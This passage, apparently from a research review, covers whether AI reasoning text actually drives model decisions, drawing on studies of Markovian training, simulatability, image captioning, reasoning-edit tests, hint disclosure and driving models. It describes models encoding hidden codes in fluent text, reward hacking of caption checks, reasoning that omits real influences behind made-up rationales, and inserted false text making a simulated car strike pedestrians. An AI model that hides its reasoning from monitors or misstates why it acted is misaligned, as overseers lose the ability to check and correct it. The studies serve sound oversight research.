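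Ordinary prose carries far fewer than 17 bits per token, since most sequences of tokens are nonsense, but the penalty for unusual text still leaves plenty of room for a code. Suppose the frozen copy is equally likely to write any of eight sentences that all mean "the car ahead is braking", and the trained writer learns to use a different one for each of the eight actions. Every sentence is still ordinary. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and here the divergence is ln 8 = 2.08. Multiplied by the weight of 0.1, it reduces the reward by 0.21. If the answering stage could previously only guess among the eight actions, the code raises its reward by as much as 2.08. Training also rescales rewards within each group of texts, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable, but the penalty is clearly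 too small to prevent the code.

A capable model could also deliberately hide information in text that looks ordinary. But neither kind of code is necessary. As in the earlier red-light example, a writer that has already decided to brake can state the decision and add a plausible reason. The text is fluent, so the penalty stays low, and it earns the full reward even if the reason is made up.

The best argument against this worry is that a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Viteri and colleagues argue that it therefore can't solve a hard problem in the time it spends reading the question, and has to work through the problem in text. This is convincing for the sum of fifteen numbers, where the trained model's text contains each running total and an error in one would make the later ones wrong. It is much less convincing for a decision that the network can make in one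 step. Braking for a car ahead may well be such a decision, since Song and colleagues' driving model planned just as well without any written reasoning.

A model can also learn to reason in tokens that people can't read. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) adds meaningless, randomly initialized tokens to a language model's vocabulary, then trains the model to reason in them. During an early phase of training, the answer can draw on the prompt and these tokens but not on the written chain of thought that accompanies them. This is a soft bottleneck because the prompt stays visible. Markovian texts are readable because the network starts out fluent in English and the penalty keeps it close to that starting point.

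### Explanations that give away the answer

The reader of the text can be a person instead of the model. Viteri and colleagues suggest training a system to write messages that help a person predict something, such as what a security camera will show next. Researchers call a model simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs, and a good explanation should make its outputs easier to predict.

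The obvious way to cheat is to put the output in the explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a score that corrects for this. By their definition, an explanation leaks if an observer can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. Leakage in concept scores is different because the extra information lies outside the stated meaning, whereas here the plain meaning reveals the answer.

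Their observer is a language model, T5-Base, trained to predict another model's outputs. For each example they check whether it predicts correctly from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. The benefit of the explanations is

gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

They calculate this separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and average the two results:

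LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. For those 90, the observer gets 81 right from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 10 points. For the other ten, it gets seven right from the input alone and five with the explanation, a loss of 20 points. Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 95%, but the LAS, which averages the two changes equally, is −5 because the explanations that didn't leak the answer made the observer less accurate.

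Hase and colleagues tested people's explanations and four types of model on two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about common sense, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In two of the model types, the explanation has no influence on the answer. In the other two, the answering stage receives both the explanation and the input, which makes the explanation a soft bottleneck.

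| Explanation | Sentence pairs: observer's accuracy (%) | Sentence pairs: LAS | Common sense: observer's accuracy (%) | Common sense: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| By-product, written without the answer | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |
| By-product, written after the answer | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| Soft bottleneck, one explanation | 93.87 | 0.55 | 82.21 | 3.76 |
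| Soft bottleneck, one explanation per possible answer | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |

On the common-sense questions, explanations written after the answer gave the observer its highest accuracy, 92.31%, but their LAS was slightly negative. About 86% of them revealed the answer.

Both by-product models write explanations that cannot affect their answers, yet the one that writes after answering scores higher on both tasks. A high LAS therefore shows only that an explanation helps somebody predict the decision, not that it took part in the decision. A model that already has its answer is well placed to write such an explanation.

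The method for detecting leaks is also imperfect. Three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 examples. T5 had classed 214 of the explanations as not leaking, but the researchers could predict the output from 87 of those. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality didn't help identify the informative explanations either. The ratings were unrelated to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation revealed the answer.

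Hase and colleagues then trained models on a reward that rises when the observer predicts correctly from the input and explanation together, and falls when it can predict from the explanation alone. With one training method, the share of leaking explanations for the common-sense questions fell from 86% to 75%, but only one of the method's four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

Markovian training rewards the probability of the output given the explanation alone, which Hase and colleagues penalise as leakage. In a hard bottleneck, the answering stage sees only the text, so every successful text must leak in their sense. Almost no explanations would count as non-leaking, and their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) metric could not distinguish a worked solution from an answer stated without reasoning.

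A better test for a hard bottleneck would be to delete the stated conclusion and check whether a reader can still reach it. A reader could work out 108 from the remaining steps if the final result were deleted from the trained model's text about the frogs. But if the number were deleted from "the difference is 108 pounds, because frogs vary in size", a reader would have no way to recover it. The test would show whether the written reasons support the answer, but not whether the model used them to find it.

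Another option is to ask the observer about a different input. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) measures how well an explanation helps people predict what the model would produce in related cases. An explanation consisting only of "brake" is of little use for predicting what the car would do if the vehicle ahead sped up. In the paper, language models' explanations helped people make such predictions for news summaries, but left much room for improvement for medical suggestions.

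### Describing an image to a reader that cannot see it

When the input is an image, the text has to replace it. Several research groups train models to describe an image well enough that a reader who has only the description can answer a question about the image. They mainly want to stop models from guessing answers without properly using the image.

*Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer. The model earns a reward for a correct answer, another for following the format, and a smaller one if the language part of the same model can answer from the caption alone. One example asks how many shipments in a stem-and-leaf plot contained exactly 56 boxes. Without the caption reward, the caption explained what kind of plot it was. With the reward, it listed all eleven values, so a reader could see from the caption that none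 was 56.

The full method raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MathVista, a collection of visual maths problems, from 61.5% to 69.4%. Training on answers and format alone reached 61.8%. In a smaller experiment, most of the gain came from simply asking for a caption, which raised accuracy from 59.0% to 62.6%. The caption reward added another two points.

Xia and colleagues expected the model to cheat by solving the problem in the caption. They instructed the text-only reader to check the caption for answers, explanations or words such as "therefore", and to reply "Hacking Sample" if it found any. Even so, training with a weak, constant penalty for drifting from the original model produced captions that contained a short chain of reasoning, followed by an empty reasoning section. A penalty that started strong and weakened over time reduced this problem.

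*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward but separates feedback on the description from feedback on the answer. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.7% when trained on answers alone and 41.5% before training. Two other models scored 1.7 and 3.5 points higher than they did when trained on answers alone.

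Li and colleagues also count how often a model answers correctly even though its description is not good enough for another model to find the answer. They call this the language shortcut rate, and report that the description reward lowered it from 10.1% to 9.8% for the seven-billion-parameter model. But their figures for the seven benchmarks average 8.7% both with and without the reward, so the improvement may not be real. For a three-billion-parameter model, the reported rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4%.

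A correct answer after a poor description may mean that the model used the image, rather than guessing from general knowledge as the name suggests. Both systems use the text-only reader only to compute the reward. When the model gives its actual answer, it still has access to the image, and Li and colleagues explicitly instruct it to reason from both the description and the image. Training checks that the description would be sufficient, but the bottleneck remains soft because the finished model can answer without relying on the description.

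*Clarification as Supervision* (Gkountouras and Titov, 2025) keeps the image hidden from the answering model both in training and in use. A describer with three billion parameters sees the image and the question and writes a description. A text-only model with 32 billion parameters then answers the question using the description. During training, the text-only model may ask for a missing detail, which a frozen copy of the describer supplies. The describer's reward is 1 for a correct answer without a request, 0.7 for a correct answer after one, and 0 for a wrong answer. The finished system allows no requests.

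The table gives accuracy in percent for the small model answering by itself, and for the pair before and after the describer's training.

| Benchmark | Small model alone | Pair, before training | Pair, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 64.5 | 59.7 | 63.8 |
| MathVision | 21.9 | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| MathVerse | 28.8 | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| MMMU | 50.1 | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| WeMath | 24.2 | 34.7 | 33.2 |
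| DynaMath | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 |
| LogicVista | 39.6 | 47.2 | 53.0 |

A description can leave out information needed for the answer. On MathVista, the pair did worse than the small model alone, even though its reader was about ten times as large, and training did not quite close the gap. With a different describer, the pair beat the small model alone by four points there, so the loss also depends on the describer. The largest gains from training came in areas such as solid geometry and angles, where one missing measurement can make a problem unsolvable. When Gkountouras and Titov tested allowing the reader to request more detail again, it still did so on 29% of MathVision problems, compared with 41% when the describer was trained only on right and wrong answers.

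MathVision provides the best evidence in these experiments that the descriptions contained more than finished answers. The small model that wrote them solved 21.9% of the problems by itself, but the pair solved 32.8% before any training. The pair could hardly have done so much better if the reader had only copied answers from the descriptions, so the reader must have worked out many answers from the information in them about the image.

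The reader also stays frozen, so it cannot learn a private code along with the describer, just as a label head trained on true concepts cannot. But the describer receives the question, so it could solve easy problems itself and put the answers in its description. Withholding the question would prevent this, but the describer would then have to record everything needed to answer any possible question, which is rarely possible in a short description of a real image.

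### Rules between experience and learning

In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) use the same term for a different arrangement. The text comes between an agent's past experience and its next round of learning, and the agent writes nothing before individual actions.

In one experiment, an agent learns to cross a maze in which some cells are coloured. Red means the best move is south, and blue means north and then east. The agent keeps a table of how valuable each move is in each cell. After every five attempts, a language model compares the most and least successful ones and writes a rule, such as "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH". The next round of learning then favours moves that agree with the rule.

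All the final rules included the meaning of red, and 60% included the meaning of blue. The rules helped the agent learn faster in a new maze with the same colours. Students who read a rule needed fewer steps in a new maze than students who saw a map of the best moves in an old one.

But when the agent reaches a red cell, it looks up the most valuable move in its table and makes it. Editing the rule changes nothing until the agent learns again. The rule also leaves out most of what the agent has learned. When Srivastava and colleagues gave the final rules to the language model and let it choose moves without the table, the model never reached the goal within the time limit.

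## Testing written reasoning by editing it

Most deployed agents are soft bottlenecks: they keep the original input in view while they act, so the written reasoning is one influence among several. Researchers measure its weight by changing the text and leaving the input alone. They compare

P(A | X, T) with P(A | X, T′)

where T is the model's own text and T′ is the altered version.

### Five edits

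Suppose a refund agent reads a customer's message and writes, "The order arrived 40 days ago. The refund period is 30 days. The request is too late, so I will decline it." It then declines the request.

| Edit | Example | If the action changes | If the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Stop after "40 days ago" | The missing sentences mattered | The choice was already settled, or the agent could work out the rest from the input |
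| Insert a mistake | "The refund period is 60 days" | The agent uses this step | The agent ignores the step, or caught the error |
| Swap in reasoning from another case | Reasoning about an order that arrived last week | The text outweighs the message | The message outweighs the text |
| Replace the text with gibberish | The same number of meaningless words | The agent needs readable text, or gibberish confuses it | The content of the text has no effect here |
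| Remove the text | Go straight to the decision | The agent needs the content or the extra computation | The agent can make this decision without writing |

An unchanged action is harder to interpret than a changed one. If the agent can see both the message and the refund policy, it can decline the request without its written reasoning, even if it normally uses that reasoning. Swapped reasoning avoids this problem because the reasoning and the input then support different actions.

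If editing a model's reasoning changes its action, the model is not ignoring that reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) treats this as a sign of greater faithfulness, but the change doesn't show why the model wrote the reasoning. In the same paper, corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often when models had split the question into smaller questions than when they had written an ordinary chain of thought, so how much a model relies on its reasoning also depends on the form of that reasoning.

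Counting changed actions misses smaller effects, so some researchers compare probabilities. *LIFT* (2025) gives this score for removing step i and everything after it, where q is the question, r the full reasoning and a the answer:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

If the refund agent declines with probability 0.95 after its full text and 0.60 after the first sentence alone, the score for the second step is ln 0.95 − ln 0.60 = 0.46. If the probability after the first sentence is already 0.93, the score is only 0.02. Truncation has one advantage over inserting a mistake, which is that an inserted sentence may clash with the sentences around it and change the answer by making the text strange.

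### Controls

The editing procedure can itself disturb the model. Taking text out and putting it back may change how the system splits it into tokens, or lose a marker that shows where the reasoning ends. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reinserted each driving model's own text using the same procedure as for altered text, with the random numbers held fixed. The planned paths stayed exactly the same in all 24 experiments. If they had changed, some of the effect of the altered text could have come from the procedure.

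Replacing the reasoning with gibberish or empty text separates the effect of what the text means from the effect of having any reasoning at all. The action must also change in the direction the new text states. The invented figures below are for two refund agents that each handle 100 late requests and write "decline" every time.

| Text the agent acts on | Requests declined by agent A | Requests declined by agent B |
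|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 90 | 90 |
| Its own text, taken out and put back | 90 | 90 |
| Text that concludes "approve" | 8 | 88 |
| Meaningless words of the same length | 55 | 89 |
| No text | 57 | 89 |

Both agents' decisions match their own text 90% of the time. Compared with having no text, Agent A declines more often when the text reads "decline" and far less often when it reads "approve", so it follows the text. Agent B decides from the message and would decline about as often whatever the text.

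A third agent might decline 50 requests under all three replacements. An experimenter who tried only the "approve" text would see 40 fewer refusals and might attribute the drop to the text's argument, although gibberish has the same effect. The direction of the change also matters in real systems. Nguyen and colleagues found that a driving model braked more when they inserted reasoning in favour of accelerating.

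### What the first editing tests found

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced most of these edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a language model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning, cut each sample after every sentence, and asked the model for an answer at each cut.

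They plotted how often the model gave the same answer with the cut text as with the full text, and measured the area above that curve. An area of zero means cutting the text never changed the answer. The table also gives the area for inserted mistakes and the accuracy in percent.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, text cut short | Area, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
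| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
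| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets, so the same model relied on its text for some tasks and hardly at all for others. On LogiQA, the text often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can rely on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

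Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model could also correct the error as it continued. The rewriting produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so some of the unchanged answers may have followed edits that weren't really mistakes.

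The researchers made two further edits to test whether the text helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the benefit did not come from extra computation alone. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in its choice of words. The researchers paraphrased only the beginning of each text and let the model finish it, because the last sentences almost always state the answer.

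The result for dots no longer holds for every model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested an OpenAI model from September 2026 without letting it write any reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, adding a list of ten numbers lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points. Removing written reasoning from such a model takes away computation as well as content, and only a comparison with meaningless text of the same length can separate the two effects.

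### Influences that the text leaves out

Editing the text cannot reveal an influence that the text never mentions, so researchers look for such influences by changing the input. They add a cue that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. If a prompt begins with several solved questions whose answers are all (A), and the model then answers (A) to a new question it would otherwise have answered differently, the pattern influenced it. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed the bias in examples of this kind, but its reasoning gave a different explanation and did not mention the examples. Nguyen and colleagues report that such cues shifted answers by up to 36%.

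As in the earlier red-light example, a model can fail this test and still pass every editing test. The cue may lead it to write a one-sided argument for (A), and that argument may then determine the answer.

Disclosure varies widely between recent models, and between the reasoning and the final answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models questions together with an answer suggested by the user, and told them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted an adopted suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer in at most one of the four repeats, and as making no difference if the model gave it in at least three.

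Nine of the models credited only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, averaged over the two kinds of suggestion. GPT-5 mini scored 0.53 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, the highest of any model.

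These figures cover only what users see at the end. Many models first write longer reasoning, which users may not see and which can mention influences that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining cases, about a third, it acknowledged the hint in both. In an extreme example from *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers.

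Training a model to be candid in its reasoning doesn't automatically make its final answers candid. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its accuracy about those suggestions rose to 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports almost the reverse pattern. In a test called "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", the added information shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". Its final answers credited the information more often than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader would therefore need to check both the reasoning and the answer to find the influence in both systems.

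GPT-6 Astra also tends to write less. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a model's behaviour is easier to monitor when its reasoning is longer. The company attributes most of GPT-6 Astra's decline on these tests to shorter and less informative reasoning.

All these rates depend on the cues that researchers chose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that such tests mostly plant one known cue and measure one behaviour defined in advance. Someone investigating a real refund decision doesn't know which of the many details in the message to remove. The paper also describes a way to find unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue, by looking for contradictions such as a model answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

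### Transplanting an agent's reasoning

Answering a quiz question is simpler than acting in an environment. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a small game where the agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, the agent sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves. It writes its reasoning (median length 1,480 tokens), then moves left, right, up or down.

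Okcu and colleagues could interrupt the agent's reasoning at any point, force an immediate choice, and read off the probability of each move. To test the text's influence on the choice, they showed the agent the grid from one decision with the beginning of its reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They did this for 396 mismatched pairs, cutting off the reasoning after about 10%, 50% and 90% of its length.

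At all three cuts, the move from the transplanted reasoning received an average probability of 0.60–0.67. The agent's original move on the grid in front of it received 0.13–0.17, less than the 0.25 expected from a random choice among four moves. After the latest cut, the agent's first choice matched the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs in which the grid and the reasoning agreed. The grid therefore still had some influence, but much less than the text. Telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

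The layout of the grid was always the same, so the transplanted text probably misled the agent mainly about its position and whether the door was open. If so, the agent was relying on the text's ordinary meaning, as a language bottleneck is supposed to ensure. The experiment can't confirm this, because it replaced the description of the scene and the argument for a move together.

Surprisingly, when given only the first tenth of a text transplanted from another grid, the agent gave that text's move a probability of about 0.6. In ordinary runs, it gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning. The pairs may have come from decisions that were settled unusually early.

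A second experiment added a short remark to the agent's reasoning, written as if the agent had checked the grid again and concluded that its current second choice was the correct move. The analysis covers the 201 cases in which the agent eventually made a move other than that second choice. The table groups these cases by the probability of the eventual move just before the remark.

| Probability of the eventual move | Cases in which the agent switched to the inserted move |
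|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the agent's choice only 9.6% of the time. A sentence supporting the agent's current first choice raised that choice's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. The effect therefore came from the sentence's content and went in the direction it stated.

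However, the inserted sentence gives no reason for its conclusion. It mentions a second look at the grid but not what the agent saw there, so the experiment shows only that the agent follows a stated conclusion. Okcu and colleagues also forced the choice immediately afterwards, so the agent could not check the claim. Lanham and colleagues let the model keep writing after an inserted mistake, and an agent allowed to do so here might have returned to its original choice.

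### Choices that settle before the text ends

Forcing the agent to choose at many points in the text also shows when its preference stops changing. Okcu and colleagues did this for 1,276 decisions, at up to 80 points in each. The preferred move changed six times on average, and in the median decision the last change came 49% of the way through the text.

In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify the sentence in which the agent stated its final choice. The agent's preference had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens, so someone reading along would usually learn the choice several hundred words after it had settled.

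Much of the text that reads like working out the move came after the preference for that move had settled. Sentences describing the grid fell from 68% of the text before that point to 29% afterwards, while sentences with reasoning about the problem rose from 25% to 45%.

The second half of the text can still matter. The researchers identify the settling point in hindsight, as the start of the last stretch in which the agent's choice didn't change. If the agent had found an error near the end and switched, the settling point would have been near the end too. The inserted sentence also overturned the agent's preference in 62.5% of cases where the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95. An operator could therefore redirect this agent by editing its text even at a point where the remaining reasoning, left alone, would not have changed the choice.

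The first half of the text had more opportunity to shape the decision, but when the agent changed its preferred move, the accuracy of its answers about its surroundings rarely changed too. For a smaller set of decisions, Okcu and colleagues stopped the agent after each sentence and asked it six questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. At least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of the 682 changes of preferred move. The agent sometimes switched from a good move to a bad one with all six answers correct. Misreading the cells around it can't explain those switches, but it could have been reconsidering its route, which the questions didn't cover.

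### When a model has to write

A model that can see the input still has to use its written reasoning if it cannot do the task without writing out the steps. Viteri and colleagues made this point about hard problems, where the network has to write down intermediate results and read them back. By this argument, text constrains a model most on such problems, and changing one of the intermediate results should change the answer.

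Lanham and colleagues' results largely support this. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. They also tested sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to control the difficulty. Reasoning changed the answer less often for easier sums and for larger models. The agent in the grid also relied on its text to choose a move. Before it had written anything, its eventual move had an average probability of 0.34, not far above chance, which may be why transplanted reasoning had such a strong effect.

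A model can follow its written reasoning even on a task where the reasoning hardly helps, as the LogiQA results showed. But when a model needs its written reasoning to do the task, its designers have a reason to expect reliance that doesn't depend on habits picked up in training.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list this need first among five conditions for monitoring a model through its reasoning. They recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and to details of the model's architecture, because some designs let a network do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

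Fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time without writing any reasoning. The estimate was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, although the Astra figure depends on the untested assumption that the model would fail a set of much longer tasks.

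Individual results do not depend on that assumption. In one test, a model has to look up an item, use the result to look up another, and so on, which should require written steps. Without writing any, GPT-5.5 was right 63% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. But GPT-6 Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles without written steps. OpenAI likewise found that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do without reasoning in text is "greatly expanded", but saw no sign that the model could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

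Even on a hard task, the argument applies only to the hard steps. An agent might need to write out a long calculation of what a customer is owed, but then approve the refund because the customer mentioned being a journalist. The agent can act on that detail without writing any steps, so it doesn't have to mention it. Following a user's suggestion is just as easy, which may partly explain why models so often leave such cues out of their written reasoning.

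## Driving models that write a reason before steering

A network can brake for a stopped car without writing anything first, so the difficulty of driving does not guarantee that the car's path depends on the written reason. The text's effect on the path depends on how it reaches the planner and what the planner learned to do with it in training.

### Two routes from text to path

At every driving step, ORION's language model describes the scene, lists the important objects and recommends an action. It then reads the image features, its three answers and a planning prompt, and produces what *ORION* (2025) calls a planning token. A separate planner turns this token into a path for the next three seconds.

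ORION's planning token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) describes as the only link between the language model and the planner. The network has access to the image features when it computes those numbers, and nothing requires them to match the words, so ORION is not the hard bottleneck it appears to be. Babu and colleagues gave the model image features and a fixed prompt that never contained the navigation command, then trained a simple classifier to read the command from the token. After the first of 32 layers, the classifier was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Frames from the same route could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have inflated the figure, but the token clearly holds information that was never put into words.

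Alpamayo's path generator starts from random noise and refines it into a path over several steps. It reads the image features directly, along with the numbers stored for the written reason. Both designs are soft bottlenecks.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber edited the text in both ORION and Alpamayo. In ORION, they replaced the three answers before the planning step. In Alpamayo, they replaced the written reason and ran the network over the new words, so that the stored numbers were the same as if the model had written those words itself.

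### How often text and action agree

Before editing anything, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the driving models' text matched their actions. They used the simulator CARLA and gave each scene one feature that mattered, such as a pedestrian or a red light. Three language models labelled the action each text recommended, and the majority label almost always matched a human's on a sample of 200. The researchers then compared this label with the speed the driving model commanded. A phrase such as "maintain speed" can fit more than one action, so they counted any overlap between the plausible readings as agreement.

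The table gives the percentage of agreement at two distances from the feature.

| Scene | ORION, 10–20 m | Alpamayo 1.5, 10–20 m | ORION, under 10 m | Alpamayo 1.5, under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 82 | 99 | 79 | 100 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94 | 56 | 92 | 47 |
| Stopped car in the car's lane | 92 | 13 | 90 | too few cases |
| Stopped car in another lane | 100 | 82 | 98 | 52 |
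| Red light | 83 | 67 | 77 | 96 |
| Green light | 84 | 55 | 88 | 50 |
| Stop sign | 74 | 100 | 76 | 95 |

At 10–20 m, ORION averaged 87% over the seven scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 67%, although Alpamayo 1.5 did better for stop signs and for pedestrians in its lane. Many of its disagreements arose because it braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for braking.

ORION's text was much less accurate. With a pedestrian in the lane, 50–72% of its texts mentioned things that were not there, compared with 17–19% for Alpamayo 1.5. When its text mentioned a traffic light that was red and less than 10 m away, the colour was right only 54% of the time. In a manual check, 14.3% of its sets of three answers contained contradictions. A planner that followed such text literally would drive badly, yet ORION's driving mostly agreed with its text.

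### ORION reacts to words but not to their meaning

Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive down an empty street. The text recommended keeping the current speed and following the lane, yet it shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 m on average.

Shuffling the words made no difference, and the planned distance still fell at 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 m on average. The researchers then replaced the whole text with repetitions of "depicts", a word that appeared in all of ORION's texts on this route. This shortened the planned distance at 90.4% of steps, by 0.846 m on average.

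They repeated these tests over nine runs and added texts that gave a clear reason to stop. The table shows the average change in planned distance.

| Inserted text | Change over three seconds (m) |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | −0.426 |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.417 |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.187 |
| An animal is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.205 |
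| The light is red, so stop | +0.220 |
| "Depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.232 |
| "Depicts", 20 times in each answer | −0.288 |
| "Depicts", 100 times in each answer | −1.220 |
| "Depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.716 |

All three warnings lengthened the path. When the simulated car drove the resulting paths, the pedestrian warning raised its average speed from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second. That warning also described the traffic light as green, which could have caused the increase, but the red-light text had the same effect.

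An answer that repeats one word 150 times is very different from the text ORION normally generates, so the size of its effect is a poor measure of how much the text affects normal driving. Shuffling is a fairer test because it keeps the same words and roughly the same length.

Strictly speaking, ORION's text influences the car's path, although Nguyen and colleagues call it epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the action without causing it. But the planner doesn't use the words for their ordinary meaning, so an operator who typed in a warning about a pedestrian could make the car go faster.

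Manalu and colleagues found a similar pattern with recorded images of real roads. Deleting ORION's text moved its path an average of 0.178 m more than paraphrasing the text did. Rewriting the stated decision as its opposite moved the path no more than paraphrasing did, but reversing the decision with a fixed template moved it 0.107 m more.

They also tested AutoVLA, which writes its path as tokens after its reasoning. When the text stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet deleting the text affected the path more than changing the stated decision did. The text therefore predicts AutoVLA's direction well, even though the path depends little on what the text means.

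### Alpamayo 1.5 follows the words, within limits

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. NVIDIA had trained it further with reinforcement learning to bring its words and actions closer together. On the empty street, a false report of a pedestrian in the lane shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.346 m on average, and a false report of a stationary car shortened it by 0.391 m. A text in favour of accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 m. Nguyen and colleagues report Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation, as −0.98, −1.04 and +0.60 respectively, so the effects were consistent as well as in the right direction.

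The effects were small in any single plan compared with the 16 m that a car moving at 8 m/s covers in two seconds. But the model keeps replanning, so the effect of a repeated false text builds up. After 5.9 seconds with the false report of a stationary car, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 m less than usual. The acceleration text made no clear difference over the same period.

The researchers then put obstacles on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted a text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without the false text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override what the cameras show when an obstacle is visually marginal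 but not when it dominates the view. Four trials per condition are too few to show whether the pedestrian's position mattered, and the stopped car differed from the pedestrians in more than its size.

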